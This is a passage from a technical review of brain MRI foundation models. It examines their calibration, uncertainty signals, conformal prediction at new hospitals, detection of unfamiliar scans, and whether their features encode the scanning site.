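| VoCo | Contrastive, public weights | 83.2% | 0.948 | 91.5% | 0.989 |
| S3D | Hidden patches, same scans pooled | 71.4% | 0.818 | 98.9% | 1.000 |
| FedMAE | Hidden patches, same scans, federated | 79.4% | 0.912 | 96.5% | 1.000 |
| BrainFedFM | Hidden patches, federated with priorities | 84.0% | 0.944 | 98.5% | 1.000 |

On multiple sclerosis, BrainFedFM and VoCo are practically tied on a test set of 115 scans. On Alzheimer's disease, AUROC is at its ceiling and no longer separates the networks, so calibration could in principle decide between them. Yu and colleagues compare the networks using reliability curves and plots of accuracy against calibration.

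But their label smoothing would distort that comparison. It is twice as strong as Asare's and sets the target for the correct class at 90% with two classes and about 87% with three. A network that learned the Alzheimer's targets perfectly would be about 87% confident and right about 98% of the time, for an ECE of about 0.11. A less accurate network would look better calibrated because its accuracy was closer to 87%. Fitting a temperature on the validation scans before the comparison would remove most of this effect.

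The Alzheimer's scores are also suspiciously high. BrainDINO's fine-tuned AUROC was 0.872 on the easier task of telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and mild cognitive impairment is a clinical diagnosis that specialists cannot reliably make from a scan. The networks may be using some difference between the groups other than disease, such as how or where the scans were made. A classifier that does this can be accurate and calibrated on familiar data but give confident wrong answers at another hospital.

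Yu and colleagues report ECE for two psychiatric datasets, and BrainFedFM had the lowest of the seven networks on both. On the dataset used to distinguish attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, its ECE was 0.068, but its balanced accuracy was only 53%, and it recognised 12% of the patients in its worst class. The test set had 28 people. On a sample that small, a perfectly calibrated network that was right half the time would have an average ECE of about 0.075, even with everyone in a single bin.

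The second dataset has 153 test scans, which the networks must classify to separate healthy controls from people with autism, depression or schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. BrainFedFM's ECE was 0.126, which is too large to be mostly chance, and the other six networks had higher ECEs. So none of the networks produced reliable probabilities on this task, even for people from the dataset they were trained on.

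All of these results concern familiar data. Yu and colleagues tested some tasks on two datasets each, but they fine-tuned the networks separately on each one, and every test set came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning labels. The ADNI-4 scans were also familiar because the pretraining data included five earlier parts of the ADNI project, though no person appeared in both.

The tests that came closest to unfamiliar data added simulated defects to the test images: motion, halved resolution and uneven brightness. BrainFedFM's balanced accuracy on ADNI-4 was 12 to 15 percentage points higher than FedMAE's under all three. On multiple sclerosis, its lead was 17 points under motion and 10 under halved resolution. The tests were scored by balanced accuracy and F1, which do not show whether the models became less confident as the images got worse.

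## Can a model's uncertainty warn that a prediction is unreliable at a new site?

A model that loses accuracy at a new hospital can still be useful if it flags the scans it is likely to get wrong, so that a radiologist can check them. The easiest flag to compute is a low probability for the model's own answer. This flag would have failed for MedSigLIP-448, whose confidence on external images averaged about 98% although it was right only 78% of the time. Researchers have developed better signals but mostly tested them on networks trained from scratch rather than on brain MRI foundation models.

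### Noise and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty about a scan has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. If a slice is too thick to show a small lesion, more training scans will not make the lesion visible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training scans would reduce it. It should be high the first time a network processes a 7-tesla scan.

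A single probability cannot separate the two. Suppose three networks each give a tumour a 50% chance of an IDH mutation. They agree that the scan is ambiguous. If they instead give 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but now the networks disagree. Entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and 0 for certainty, and it splits the total:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)+I$$

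The first term is the average uncertainty of the K networks, and I, the mutual information, comes from their disagreement. The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases. In the first case, all of it is noise. In the second, 0.65 bits are noise and 0.35 bits come from lack of knowledge.

### Ensembles, dropout and evidential outputs

Developers build a deep ensemble by training the same network several times from different random starting weights and comparing the outputs. The networks tend to agree on scans like those in the training data and to differ more on other scans. Training several networks takes a lot of computing time. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (Shet, Liang and Zhang, 2026), each training run took about 29 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

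Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal features to zero during training, and developers normally switch it off afterwards. With Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run each scan through the network 10 to 50 times and use the spread of the answers as the epistemic uncertainty. The theory assumes that the network also trained with dropout, which may not hold for a pretrained encoder. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of dropout in brain tumour segmentation, warns that a model can have a high AUROC, the usual score, while staying confident about a few clinically critical errors. A high AUROC only requires the model to rank most wrong voxels as more uncertain than correct ones.

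An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence e for each class instead of a probability. With K classes, the probabilities and the uncertainty u are

$$p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1)$$

With two classes and no evidence for either, the probabilities are 50% each and the uncertainty u is 1. With 40 units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are still 50%, but u is 0.02. In principle, a single run can therefore distinguish an ambiguous scan from an unfamiliar one. But training rewards the model for producing evidence on familiar scans, and nothing forces the evidence to drop on unfamiliar ones unless the developers include such scans in training.

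Linear probes trained on the same embeddings from a frozen encoder end up almost identical even when they start from different weights, because their training loss has a single minimum. Training each probe on a different sample of patients creates some disagreement, but this reflects only uncertainty about the probe's weights. If the encoder turns a new scanner's images into misleading embeddings, every probe receives them. An ensemble of different encoders, or of separately fine-tuned networks, should give a better warning.

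No published study appears to have tested whether ensembles, dropout or evidential outputs can warn that a brain-specific foundation model's predictions are unreliable at an unfamiliar hospital. Many FOMO25 teams averaged several networks, but FOMO25 did not score how much those networks disagreed.

### Scoring a warning

A warning signal should rank the failures first. To draw a risk–coverage curve, a tester sorts the scans from least to most uncertain, keeps the first k and calculates their average error, R_k. Coverage here is the share of scans kept. For segmentation the error of a scan is usually 1 minus its Dice, and the area under the curve for n scans is

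$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{R_1+R_2+\cdots+R_n}{n}$$

For four scans with errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, a signal that ranks them in that order has an area of 0.146, the lowest possible. A signal that ranks the worst scan second has an area of 0.242. The difference, 0.096, is the excess area, which leaves out the 0.146 that no ranking could avoid.

For prediction intervals, coverage instead means the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. Testers report it alongside the average interval width.

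### Tumour outlines from ordinary networks

Shet and colleagues compared a single segmentation network with an ensemble of three on 271 held-out tumour cases, using nnU-Nets trained from scratch. They then degraded the scans with simulated noise, blur, uneven brightness and contrast changes. Under severe uneven brightness, the single network's average Dice fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its calibration error rose by about 25%, but its uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement within the ensemble rose by 23% under severe uneven brightness and by 31% under severe blur.

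Disagreement between the networks is therefore the more sensitive signal, but the damage was mild and simulated. A rise in average disagreement does not show that a hospital could set a threshold that catches the bad outlines. On 450 unseen cases from the challenge's validation set, the main failure was missing small satellite tumours, and the researchers could not check from the challenge outputs whether disagreement flagged them. Disagreement would not flag a tumour that every network missed.

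Le, Tran and Le (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*. They trained networks on BraTS and tested them on 357 patients from UTSW-Glioma, then trained on UTSW-Glioma and tested on 74 BraTS patients. They counted a scan as a failure if its Dice score was in the lowest 20% of its test set. Besides entropy and ensembles, they tested test-time augmentation, which runs one network on altered copies of a scan, and their own method, context transport. Context transport replaces the mean and spread of the network's internal features with values from training scans and measures how much the predicted outline changes.

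| Signal | Networks | AUROC, BraTS to UTSW | AUROC, UTSW to BraTS | Failures caught by reviewing 20% of scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.807 | 0.760 | 56% |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 | 0.893 | 0.790 | 65% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3 | 0.899 | 0.808 | 65% |
| Context transport | 1 | 0.893 | 0.842 | 64% |
| Context transport and entropy | 1 | 0.895 | 0.826 | 67% |

The last column averages these two transfers with two tests on familiar data. The signals are useful but miss about a third of the failures. Reviewing scans at random would catch 20% of them, and a perfect signal would catch them all. The differences between the best four are small, and with only 74 BraTS patients the intervals in that direction are wide (0.64 to 0.95 for the ensemble). Le and colleagues also chose their combined signal using these data.

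Their definition of failure is relative, so exactly a fifth of the scans fail at every hospital, however good or bad the outlines are. This means the test shows which scans to check first, but not whether the hospital should use the model.

Uncertainty can also raise false alarms. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined three programs that outline the hippocampus, a structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The combined uncertainty flagged about 35 of every 100 scans, and roughly 15 of those were real failures.

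### A network built around scanner physics

Borges, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition-invariant brain MRI segmentation with informative uncertainties*, trained a network to outline grey matter, white matter and fluid, and tried to make its uncertainty respond directly to scanner settings. They had quantitative maps of 27 people, which record tissue properties such as T1 in physical units. From these maps, they could calculate how the same brain would look under any settings, using equations like the one for the spin echo. During training, they simulated several versions of one brain, gave the network the settings used for each, and penalised it if its internal features differed between versions.

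The researchers varied the inversion time, a delay that controls T1 contrast, from 600 to 1,200 milliseconds in training and from 100 to 2,000 in the harder test. In that test, white-matter volumes for the same person varied by 0.4% with their method and 5.1% with an ordinary network.

They estimated uncertainty with 50 Monte Carlo dropout runs per scan and a second network output that learned the noise in each voxel. The noise term was several orders of magnitude smaller than the dropout estimate, so they left it out of the analysis. The physics-aware network's volume intervals widened for settings outside the training range, and most still overlapped the true volume. The ordinary network's intervals stayed about as narrow as they were inside that range, even where its volumes were wrong.

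This is the behaviour a hospital would want, but Borges and colleagues showed it only on simulated scans. They also ran the method on 614 real scans from 11 sites of ABIDE, an autism research collection, where it gave consistent volumes across sites. A network trained on a single simulated setting overestimated white matter at two of the sites. But all the sites used Siemens scanners, and this test did not check whether uncertainty was higher where the outlines were worse.

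### Conformal prediction with 99 scans

The signals above only rank scans. Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a set of answers, or an interval, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled scans that the model did not train on.

Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled scans and wants 90% coverage. For each scan, it calculates a score that is high when the model is wrong. For a brain-age model, the score can be the gap between predicted and true age. The hospital takes the 90th smallest score, q. For a new person, it reports the predicted age plus or minus q.

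The guarantee comes from a counting argument. Add the new person's unknown score to the other 99. If the 100 people are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than q exactly when its rank is 90 or lower (ignoring ties), which happens with probability 90/100. Nothing in this argument requires the model to be accurate or its errors to be bell-shaped. In general, with n scans and an allowed error rate α, the hospital takes the score with rank

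$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The rank cannot exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1, as *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (2025) notes. For example, 90% coverage requires at least nine scans.

For a diagnosis, the score can be 1 minus the probability given to the correct answer. If q is 0.7, the set for a new patient contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a tumour an 80% chance of mutation, the set contains only "mutated". At 60%, it contains both answers, so the result is undecided. For yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling leaves these sets unchanged because it keeps the order of the scores.

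The 90% is an average over patients and over possible calibration sets, which leaves room for two problems. The first is that coverage can fall well below 90% when the calibration set is small. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, calibrated a classifier of tissue images many times with ten images each. The average coverage was above 90%, but 19% of the calibrated models covered less than 85% of new images, close to the 20% expected in theory (0.85¹⁰). The shortfall disappeared only at 200 images. With a calibration set of 99, the long-run coverage at a given hospital will usually lie between about 83% and 95%.

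The other problem arises when a condition is rare. In UPENN-GBM, where 3.1% of tumours have the IDH mutation, a program that always answers "no mutation" has a coverage of 97% but misses every mutated tumour. Calibrating each class separately fixes this, but it needs at least nine mutated tumours, and finding that many takes about 290 patients.

### What a new scanner does to the guarantee

The counting argument fails on a new scanner because the new person's score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Suppose a brain-age model's errors at its original hospital are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 4 years, so q is 6.6 years. If the new hospital's scanner makes everyone look 5 years older, the interval contains the true age for only 65% of people. The interval's width doesn't change, so it gives the new hospital no warning.

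*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) says that collections such as ADNI, ABIDE and UK Biobank are not exchangeable because they differ in field strength, manufacturer-specific pulse sequences and the populations scanned. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled a test set to change its mix of classes and showed that this prevalence shift also breaks conformal prediction's coverage guarantee.

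How far coverage falls at a new site varies widely. *Brain-PACE* (2026) tested two versions of a brain-ageing model that gives its own prediction intervals, without conformal calibration. Coverage stayed close to the target in one outside group of volunteers. In another, the 90% intervals contained the true value for 82.7% of people with one version and 73.8% with the other, and coverage fell most in people with mild cognitive impairment. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models on kidney disease records rather than images. Four met a 90% conformal target on the first dataset, but all five covered fewer than 25% of patients on the second.

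Pooled results can hide such losses. If one hospital has 98% coverage and an equally large one has 82%, the pooled coverage is 90%. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) found this kind of cancellation in intensive care records.

### Repairing the guarantee, and the cost in labels

Calibrating on labelled scans from the new hospital reliably restores the guarantee, but it does not improve the model. In the brain-age example, q rises from 6.6 to about 10.1 years, which makes the intervals about 50% wider. Subtracting the five-year offset first would return them to their old width, and the hospital could estimate that offset by setting aside some of the same labelled scans.

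How many labels a site can get depends on what the model predicts. Labels for brain age are easy to get because hospitals record patients' birth dates, but each label for the IDH mutation requires tumour tissue from an operation. Calibrating on 99 mutated tumours would take about 300 patients where a third of tumours are mutated, and about 3,200 in a group like UPENN-GBM, where about 3% are.

Weighted conformal prediction tries to avoid local labels. It gives each home scan a weight w that measures how much more common such scans are at the new hospital than at home, and takes the smallest q for which

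$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q} w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j+w_{\text{new}}}\ge 0.9$$

where s is a home scan's score and w_new is the weight of the new scan. If all weights are 1, this again gives the 90th smallest of 99 scores. In practice, a classifier learns the weights by trying to tell unlabelled scans from the new hospital apart from home scans.

The method assumes that the same image implies the same probability of each label at both sites, as *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) explains. It can therefore handle a hospital that has more 1.5-tesla scans than the home site, but not one that uses a different rule for drawing tumour edges. It also fails under a pure prevalence shift, where the same scan can imply a 60% risk of mutation in one collection and 9% in another. If the hospital knows its prevalence, it can weight the calibration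 patients by class instead.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose nine of the 99 home scans resemble the new hospital's and get a weight of 10, while the other 90 get 0.1. A standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², gives an effective sample of only 11 scans. If the new scan has a weight of 12, it makes up more than 10% of the total weight, no finite q satisfies the condition, and the interval has to include every possible age. If no home scan resembles the new ones, for example because the home site lacks that type of scanner, there are no relevant scans to reweight. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) proposes capping the weights and aiming for slightly more than the desired coverage.

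*Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran, 2026) is the closest test on a foundation model. It adapted MedSAM, a general medical segmentation model, to BraTS 2020 and calculated 90% intervals for the volume of each part of a tumour, using 66 scans for calibration and 73 for testing. The upper and lower margins could differ because the model drew the dead core of tumours too small and the swelling too large. This made the intervals 8% to 14% narrower than symmetric intervals. The observed coverage was statistically compatible with 90% for every part.

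A test on 73 scans is a weak check of coverage. If 66 of them are covered, the true coverage could be from about 81% to 96%. The test scans also came from the same collection as the training scans, so the result does not show how the method performs at a new hospital.

*Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (Huang and Razavian, 2026) is the broadest comparison of conformal sets on foundation models. It used linear probes for eye photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Models pretrained on the same kind of image gave smaller sets for slides and X-rays, but not for eye photographs. The comparison included no brain MRI, and no published study appears to have tested conformal sets on a brain-specific foundation model.

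### Detecting unfamiliar scans

Another approach ignores the model's answer and checks whether the scan itself looks unfamiliar. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance between the scan's embedding e and the average embedding μ of the home scans:

$$d=(e-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)$$

Σ is the covariance of the home embeddings, so a difference counts for more in directions where home scans hardly vary.

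Distance-based methods detect unfamiliar images much better than confidence-based ones. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) tested both on a frozen general-purpose encoder with tissue, X-ray and skin images. Confidence-based detectors had an average AUROC of about 0.56, compared with 0.85 for the Mahalanobis distance. On the skin images, however, no method exceeded 0.60.

A model can be right about an unfamiliar scan, though. If it works well on a new scanner, a good detector of unfamiliar scans will still flag every image from that scanner. In fetal ultrasound, *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) found that networks trained to recognise the scanner were the best at detecting shifted images, but networks trained on the clinical task were better at withholding wrong answers to that task.

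One study, *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026), has tested such distances with 3DINO on brain scans. The researchers trained nnU-Nets to outline the hippocampus at one site and tested them at two others, where Dice fell from 0.90 to 0.79 and 0.55. They ran a similar test on prostate MRI, and for 3DINO they report only the average result across the two tasks.

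Ranking scans by the distance of 3DINO's whole-image embedding gave an excess area of 0.065 within each site. Using only the parts of the image under the predicted outline reduced this to 0.035. DINOv3, a model pretrained on natural images, reached 0.026 when the researchers also drew the outline onto the scan, about the same as disagreement in an ensemble of five networks. A distance based only on the outline's shape, with no foundation model, reached 0.027. The whole-image embedding mainly reflected what a site's scans look like, which is a poor guide to whether a particular outline is right.

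The same study shows that pooling scans across sites can make a detector look better than it is. Dice at the prostate sites ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, so a detector could score well on the pooled scans just by ranking sites with low Dice below those with high Dice. One simple distance measure had an excess area of 0.055 on pooled scans but a worse 0.075 within sites.

### Predicting which hospital will fail

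Before it labels any scans, a hospital may also want to know whether a model will work on its scans in general. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, tested three ways to predict this. They trained a linear probe to recognise the MRI sequence from the frozen features of encoders including BrainIAC, BrainFM, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D. They trained the probe on 16 public datasets and tested it on the seventeenth, repeated this for each dataset in turn, and compared the scores on the ten that contain more than one sequence.

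Average confidence is the mean of the highest probability that the probe gives each scan. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of training scans above it equals the probe's accuracy, then uses the share of new scans above the same threshold as the predicted accuracy. The third score, which Luu and Tuchinov introduced, clusters the new scans without labels and measures whether the clusters differ from one another in the same directions as the sequences do in the training data.

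The table gives Spearman correlations between each score and the probe's real accuracy. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Score | Ranking new datasets for one encoder | Ranking whole encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| Cluster score | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Confidence is a good guide to which encoder works better overall, but it gives almost no information about which new dataset a given encoder will fail on, which is what a hospital needs to know once it has chosen its model. Accuracy estimates based on thresholded confidence were also off by 25 percentage points on average.

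The cluster score does better, but its average correlation of 0.37 across 11 sets of features is still modest. All 11 were tested on the same ten datasets, and a single correlation over ten datasets can easily be off by 0.3. The score worked best for 3DINO (0.79) and SAM-Med3D (0.92), whose embeddings group clearly by sequence. Early dementia changes a scan far less than a switch from T1 to T2 does, so clusters in a real diagnostic task would more likely reflect the scanner or the patient's age than the disease.

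*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to confidence. It calibrates confidence separately for each class and reports accurate performance estimates on natural and medical images with various acquisition shifts. Confidence can reveal a loss of accuracy when a shift moves scans closer to the decision boundary, because the probabilities then drop too. It fails when the shift moves scans well onto the wrong side of the boundary.

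If a hospital can label even a few scans, Luu and Tuchinov advise testing the probe on them. With 50 labelled scans and a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy would typically be within about seven percentage points of the true value, far closer than the estimates from thresholded confidence.

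## Do the models' features reveal where a scan was made, and does pretraining put that there?

When Joham and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a scan was to 3DINO, the embedding of the whole image mostly reflected the scan's site. A classifier built on such features can learn to recognise hospitals instead of diseases. Researchers check for this problem by trying to predict the site from the features. Most of the evidence suggests that a high score reflects information already in the scans rather than something the model learned in pretraining.

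### Telling sites apart without a foundation model

In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) took T1 scans of 592 people, half from the Cambridge study Cam-CAN and half from UK Biobank, with the two halves matched by age and sex. Both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners with similar settings. The researchers removed the skull from the images, corrected the bias field, aligned the brains and standardised the brightness, which left differences that were hard to spot by eye. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, still identified the right study for 97% of the scans. With maps of grey matter instead of images, it was right for 80% to 97%, depending on the software and the alignment.

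They then measured the effect on a simple task, predicting a person's sex. After they stretched the brains to a common size, accuracy was 80% with men and women balanced in both studies. When all the women came from Cam-CAN and all the men from UK Biobank, it rose to 99%, because recognising the study was enough to predict sex. An 80/20 split between the sexes, reversed between the studies, raised it to 85%. A classifier trained only on UK Biobank was right for 62% of people in Cam-CAN, compared with 78% for one trained and tested within Cam-CAN.

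Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, ran a similar test on 35,320 scans from 17 studies, after removing some scans from the two largest. They trained a random forest on 55 volumes and 70 cortical thicknesses per brain instead of images. These physical measurements should depend on the scanner much less than brightness does, but the model still identified the correct study for 71.5% of healthy people, compared with 6% to 8% by guessing. Using only age and sex gave 37.9% accuracy, so part of the signal came from the people each study recruited. The model often confused studies with similar participants, but it hardly ever confused the Human Connectome Project, which scanned at one site under strict rules, with another study.

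### How a site probe works

A researcher trains a linear probe on a foundation model's frozen embeddings to predict the site where each scan was made. The researcher then tests the probe on new people scanned at the same sites, so the result shows whether the embeddings contain information about the site, but not whether the model works at a new site.

Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, ran the most thorough set of these probes on brain MRI. Balanced accuracy is hard to compare between tasks, since guessing gives 50% with two classes and 17% with six. Rahbar therefore rescaled it:

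$$d=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathrm{bAcc}-1/K}{1-1/K}\right)$$

Here bAcc is the balanced accuracy and K is the number of classes. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect classification. For example, a balanced accuracy of 96% across six sites gives a score of 0.95, and 70% across two sexes gives 0.40.

The cut-off at zero slightly raises the average scores of weak probes. A useless probe for a two-class target should score a little above chance on half of the random splits and a little below on the other half, but the formula turns the below-chance scores into zeros. With about 164 test people, as in Rahbar's main experiment, its average score would be about 0.03 instead of zero.

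Age is a number, so Rahbar scored it with R², the share of the variation in age that the probe explains. Like the site score, R² has a maximum of 1, but it measures something different, so comparisons between age and site are only approximate.

### Three encoders at five depths

Rahbar tested three copies of SwinUNETR, a five-stage transformer network whose embeddings grow from 48 numbers in the first stage to 768 in the last. One copy had BrainSegFounder's weights, which were pretrained on brain MRI, another had been trained on CT scans, and the third had random weights. The T1 scans came from 546 people at six sites of ABIDE-I, the first part of the autism collection. Each score is an average over 50 random splits, with 70% of the people used for training and 30% for testing.

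| Stage | Site, brain-pretrained | Site, CT-pretrained | Site, untrained | Best of age, sex and autism, brain-pretrained | Best of age, sex and autism, CT-pretrained | Best of age, sex and autism, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
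| 5 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Site was far easier to predict than anything about the person, and the untrained network did as well as the pretrained encoders. At the last stage, the untrained network scored 0.956, the brain-pretrained encoder 0.948 and the CT-pretrained encoder 0.926. On six different sites from ABIDE-II, they scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.79, respectively.

Across 200 matched splits of ABIDE-I, the untrained network led the brain-pretrained encoder by an average of 0.007 and the CT-pretrained one by 0.018. Rahbar reports a p-value below 10⁻¹⁷ for the claim that the untrained network was no worse. That p-value overstates the certainty because all 200 splits reuse the same 546 people, but a difference this small would not matter in practice.

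The result also held for other untrained networks. Rahbar initialized a SwinUNETR, a plain vision transformer and a convolutional ResNet with three sets of random weights each. Their average site scores at the last stage were 0.97, 0.92 and 0.99, respectively.

A tie at the last stage is weak evidence by itself, because scores near 0.95 leave pretraining little room to raise them. The first stage is more informative because scores there were about 0.7, and the brain-pretrained encoder led the untrained one by only 0.03. Pretraining's largest lead was at the second stage, where the CT-pretrained encoder scored 0.91 and the untrained one 0.85.

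### Predicting the site from a thumbnail

Rahbar's other control used no network. Each scan was shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, and a probe on those 1,728 brightness values predicted the site with a score of 0.95. The same values predicted sex with a score of only 0.33 and age with an R² of 0.07.

Each voxel of these thumbnails is about 14 millimetres wide, so the signal can't come from fine noise or sharpness. Head position, the amount of neck and face in the picture, and gradual changes in brightness across the head would all still be visible. Rahbar deliberately kept the preprocessing light, with no skull removal, bias-field correction or alignment to a standard brain. The images were also cropped to a cube about 163 millimetres a side. Many heads are longer than that, so the parts cut off depend on how staff at each site positioned the scan.

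More thorough preprocessing would remove some of these cues and might lower the score, but probably not by much. Glocker and colleagues applied all three omitted steps in 2019, and their classifier still separated two similar studies almost perfectly.

The thumbnail result also makes the untrained network's result less surprising. A random filter still responds to brightness and texture, and averaging its responses over the whole scan gives a crude summary of the image. A few hundred different summaries are enough for a linear probe to separate six sites.

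### Scanners or people?

A site score can also reflect differences in who was scanned at each site. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used ABIDE-I participants whose average age was 13 at Yale and 28 at Caltech, and one of the sites in Rahbar's test had scanned only males.

Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the embeddings and retrained the site probes. The score stayed at 0.94 for the brain-pretrained encoder, went from 0.91 to 0.90 for the CT-pretrained one and fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the untrained one. These figures come from a single split, and scores usually vary by 0.03 to 0.05 between splits, so even the largest drop may be partly due to chance.

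The recorded differences between people therefore explain little of the signal. Unrecorded ones, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could explain more. Fully separating the effects of people and scanners requires scans of the same people on several machines, which ABIDE does not include.

Two further checks gave similar results. A small neural network predicted the site no better than the linear probe, so the linear scores do not understate the signal. When the study was repeated with 4.6 times as many voxels, the site scores stayed at 0.93 to 0.95 in the last two stages, and the best score for age, sex or autism rose only from 0.41 to 0.43.

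### Did pretraining help with anything else?

Rahbar also checked whether pretraining beat random weights on any target. There were 30 comparisons, covering two pretrained encoders, three targets (age, sex and autism) and five stages, and a lead of at least 0.05 counted as an advantage.

On a single split, pretraining had five such advantages. The largest was for autism at the second stage, where the brain-pretrained encoder scored 0.241 and the untrained one 0.084. Averaged over 50 splits, that gap shrank to 0.023, and pretraining was ahead by at least 0.05 in only one of the 30 comparisons. That comparison was also for autism at the second stage, but with the CT-pretrained encoder (0.153 against 0.094), and the intervals overlapped. The untrained encoder was ahead by at least 0.05 in nine comparisons.

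This is a useful warning about small test sets, since a paper that reported only the first split could have presented five results as benefits of pretraining. It is weaker evidence that pretraining is useless. All the encoders predicted these targets poorly, and autism is very hard to detect on a structural scan, so the test may have been unable to reveal a real benefit, as Rahbar acknowledges.

For predicting age, the choice of stage mattered more than pretraining. With the finer voxels, R² was 0.36 to 0.43 at the third stage and 0.02 to 0.13 at the last. Users often take the last stage as the embedding, but in ABIDE-I that stage had the strongest site signal and the weakest information about people. In ABIDE-II, the site score stopped rising after the third stage.

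### An encoder whose site signal did grow

Both of Rahbar's pretrained encoders were SwinUNETRs. Luu and Tuchinov tested a wider range of models on 4,167 scans, predicting which of 17 public datasets each scan came from. Their scores are plain balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 0.06.

| Features | Balanced accuracy for the dataset |
|---|---|
| 26 hand-designed image statistics | 0.92 |
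| Untrained convolutional network | 0.94 |
| BrainIAC | 0.84 |
| BrainFM | 0.93 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.94 |
| 3DINO's network with random weights | 0.79 |
| 3DINO after pretraining | 0.95 |

The untrained convolutional network again matched the pretrained models, but 3DINO is an exception. Its vision transformer scored 0.79 with random weights and 0.95 after pretraining, so 3DINO's pretraining clearly made it easier to identify a scan's dataset from the features.

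The untrained convolutional network also picked up the signal from the same scans, so pretraining did not necessarily create it. More likely, this transformer's random weights blurred the image and pretraining sharpened it. The transformer's accuracy at recognising the MRI sequence rose by a similar amount, from 0.76 to 0.95. Pretraining seems to have made 3DINO record the scan more accurately in general, including the parts that differ between datasets.

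The hand-designed statistics are a less clean control than Rahbar's thumbnails because they include the original voxel dimensions and the raw brightness scale. Each of these is nearly enough to identify a dataset, and the encoders received neither directly. The 17 datasets also differ in disease, sequence and preprocessing, so telling them apart is a different task from telling apart six hospitals that scanned for the same study. This difference may be why Rahbar's untrained vision transformers did better than 3DINO's.

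BrainIAC had the lowest score of the pretrained models. Luu and Tuchinov did not test BrainIAC's own network with random weights, so it is unclear whether pretraining raised or lowered its score.

### Models of brain activity

Functional MRI (fMRI) takes a series of images over several minutes to track blood oxygen, which changes with brain activity. Tao and colleagues tested two fMRI foundation models. BrainLM learned by filling in hidden parts of the signals from 424 brain regions, and SwiFT learned from whole volumes by a contrastive method. The researchers froze both models and trained classifiers to predict the site and the diagnosis. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on connectivity, the table of correlations between the signals of every pair of regions.

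The figures below are plain accuracies for logistic regression. The last column is calculated from the numbers of patients and controls in each collection.

| Collection | Target | BrainLM | SwiFT | Connectivity | Always giving the commoner diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN, 7 sites | Site | 55% | 44% | 34% | |
| FBIRN, 7 sites | Schizophrenia | 48% | 65% | 74% | 51% |
| ADHD-200, 9 sites | Site | 94% | 89% | 74% | |
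| ADHD-200, 9 sites | Attention deficit | 65% | 70% | 66% | 64% |
| ABIDE-I, 17 sites | Site | 84% | 89% | 67% | |
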